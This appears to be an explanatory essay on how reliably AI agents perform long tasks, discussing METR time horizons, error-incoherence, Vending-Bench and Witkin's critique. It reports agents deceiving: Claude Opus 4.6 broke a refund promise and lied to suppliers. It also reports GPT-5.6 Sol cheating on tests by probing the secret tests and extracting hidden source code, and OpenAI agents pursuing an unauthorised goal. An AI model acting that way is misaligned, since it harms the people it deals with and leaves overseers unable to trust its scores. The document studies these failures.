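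Work that requires judgement is harder still for agents. In one of the new tests, models had to design ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The same article reports that the best models' designs had nevertheless improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

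### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Success rates don't reveal what kind of mistake an agent makes. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to do something different on each attempt. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has pure bias, while one that keeps changing its answer has high variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

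The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on hard ones. The researchers also trained small neural networks to act as optimisers, moving step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so nearly all the remaining error was random.

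Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The difference matters because an agent's owner could correct many random mistakes, but not consistent ones, by running the agent several times and taking a majority vote. The vote would have to come before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

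One weakness of error-incoherence is that it measures the proportion of error due to variance, so it can rise even when an agent's bias and variance both fall. Suppose a heating system is meant to keep a room at 20°C, but the temperature averages 22°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1, so variance makes up 20% of the error. A better system averages 20.5°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. Its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is 0.64, so variance makes up 72% of the error. By this measure the better system is much less coherent, even though it steers the room's temperature more reliably.

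The tasks also had correct answers or working solutions, and most were short. A model that answers the same physics question differently each time may not know the answer, so its inconsistency is poor evidence about whether it would pursue a goal consistently over months. The result is more convincing as a warning about long chains of reasoning than as a forecast of how a very capable agent would behave.

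### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in commercial settings, built Vending-Bench to test whether agents perform consistently over a longer period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, ordering stock and setting prices. In the first edition, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its initial $500 into about $2,200 on average, more than a human player made, but in its worst run it lost money. Agents typically failed because they never recovered from a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived.

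The second edition, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and takes thousands of messages. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 kept pursuing its goal and finished with about $8,000 on average, far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can run a business for a year because most of that year consists of short decisions, and the agent can see from each day's sales whether its prices and orders were sensible. A bad order costs a few dollars, and the agent can order something else the next week. This is closed-loop control of a system that tolerates mistakes, so it is far less demanding than a year-long task in METR's sense.

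Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Both increased the balance, although a real shop owner would probably not have wanted either.

### A high score for the wrong result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions to learn what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

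| How METR counted attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the margin of error extends to more than five years of full-time work.

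The scoring program's target region contained every submission that passed its tests, while the researchers' contained only those that did the work within the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than twenty times as long when measured against the first region as against the second. As in the experiments on over-optimisation, the score stopped being a good guide to what people wanted, but here the model often needed considerable skill to find and exploit a weakness in the test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test worked together towards a goal that nobody had authorised.

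These cases weaken the idea that poor reliability will keep AI systems from steering effectively towards anything dangerous, because an agent that seems unreliable at the task its designers intended may be quite reliable at another. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the problem may be partly fixable. METR was also reassured that the cheating was easy to see, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have become better at hiding them.

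### Tasks with one attempt and no answer key

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He relies partly on a list, published by METR's own researchers, of ways their test tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, no task involves other independent agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

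His conclusion goes too far. On the same kinds of tasks, agents have progressed from a few minutes of work to many hours, and OpenAI's researchers have seen large gains on their own less tidy tasks. But test tasks differ from large human projects in ways that matter for steering. The Great Leap Forward failed largely because frightened people lied in their reports and nobody could check them, whereas a program checks agents' work on METR's tasks by running hidden tests. Large human projects, which usually miss their budgets or deadlines, also have to deal with suppliers, voters and courts.

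The agent also gets a fresh start on each of its six attempts at a task. If it deletes an important file, METR restores it before the next attempt. Within an attempt, the agent can usually run its code, read the error message and try again, which makes many of its mistakes harmless. An agent that sets off a bank run or releases a virus can't undo it and try again.

An agent with a long horizon in working time can't necessarily control events over a long period. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in about 20 months. An agent might finish that work in a few weeks. But eradicating smallpox took more than ten years, partly because vaccinators had to wait for each new outbreak, and a faster worker would still have had to wait. Over such a period, an agent has to keep its goal, notice slow changes in the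 world and avoid any mistake it can't undo.

Tests of a few days are bad at detecting rare mistakes of that last kind. Suppose an agent running a long project has a 1% chance each month of making one. Its chance of getting through ten years without one is about 30%, but the mistake would appear in only about one in 430 one-week tests.
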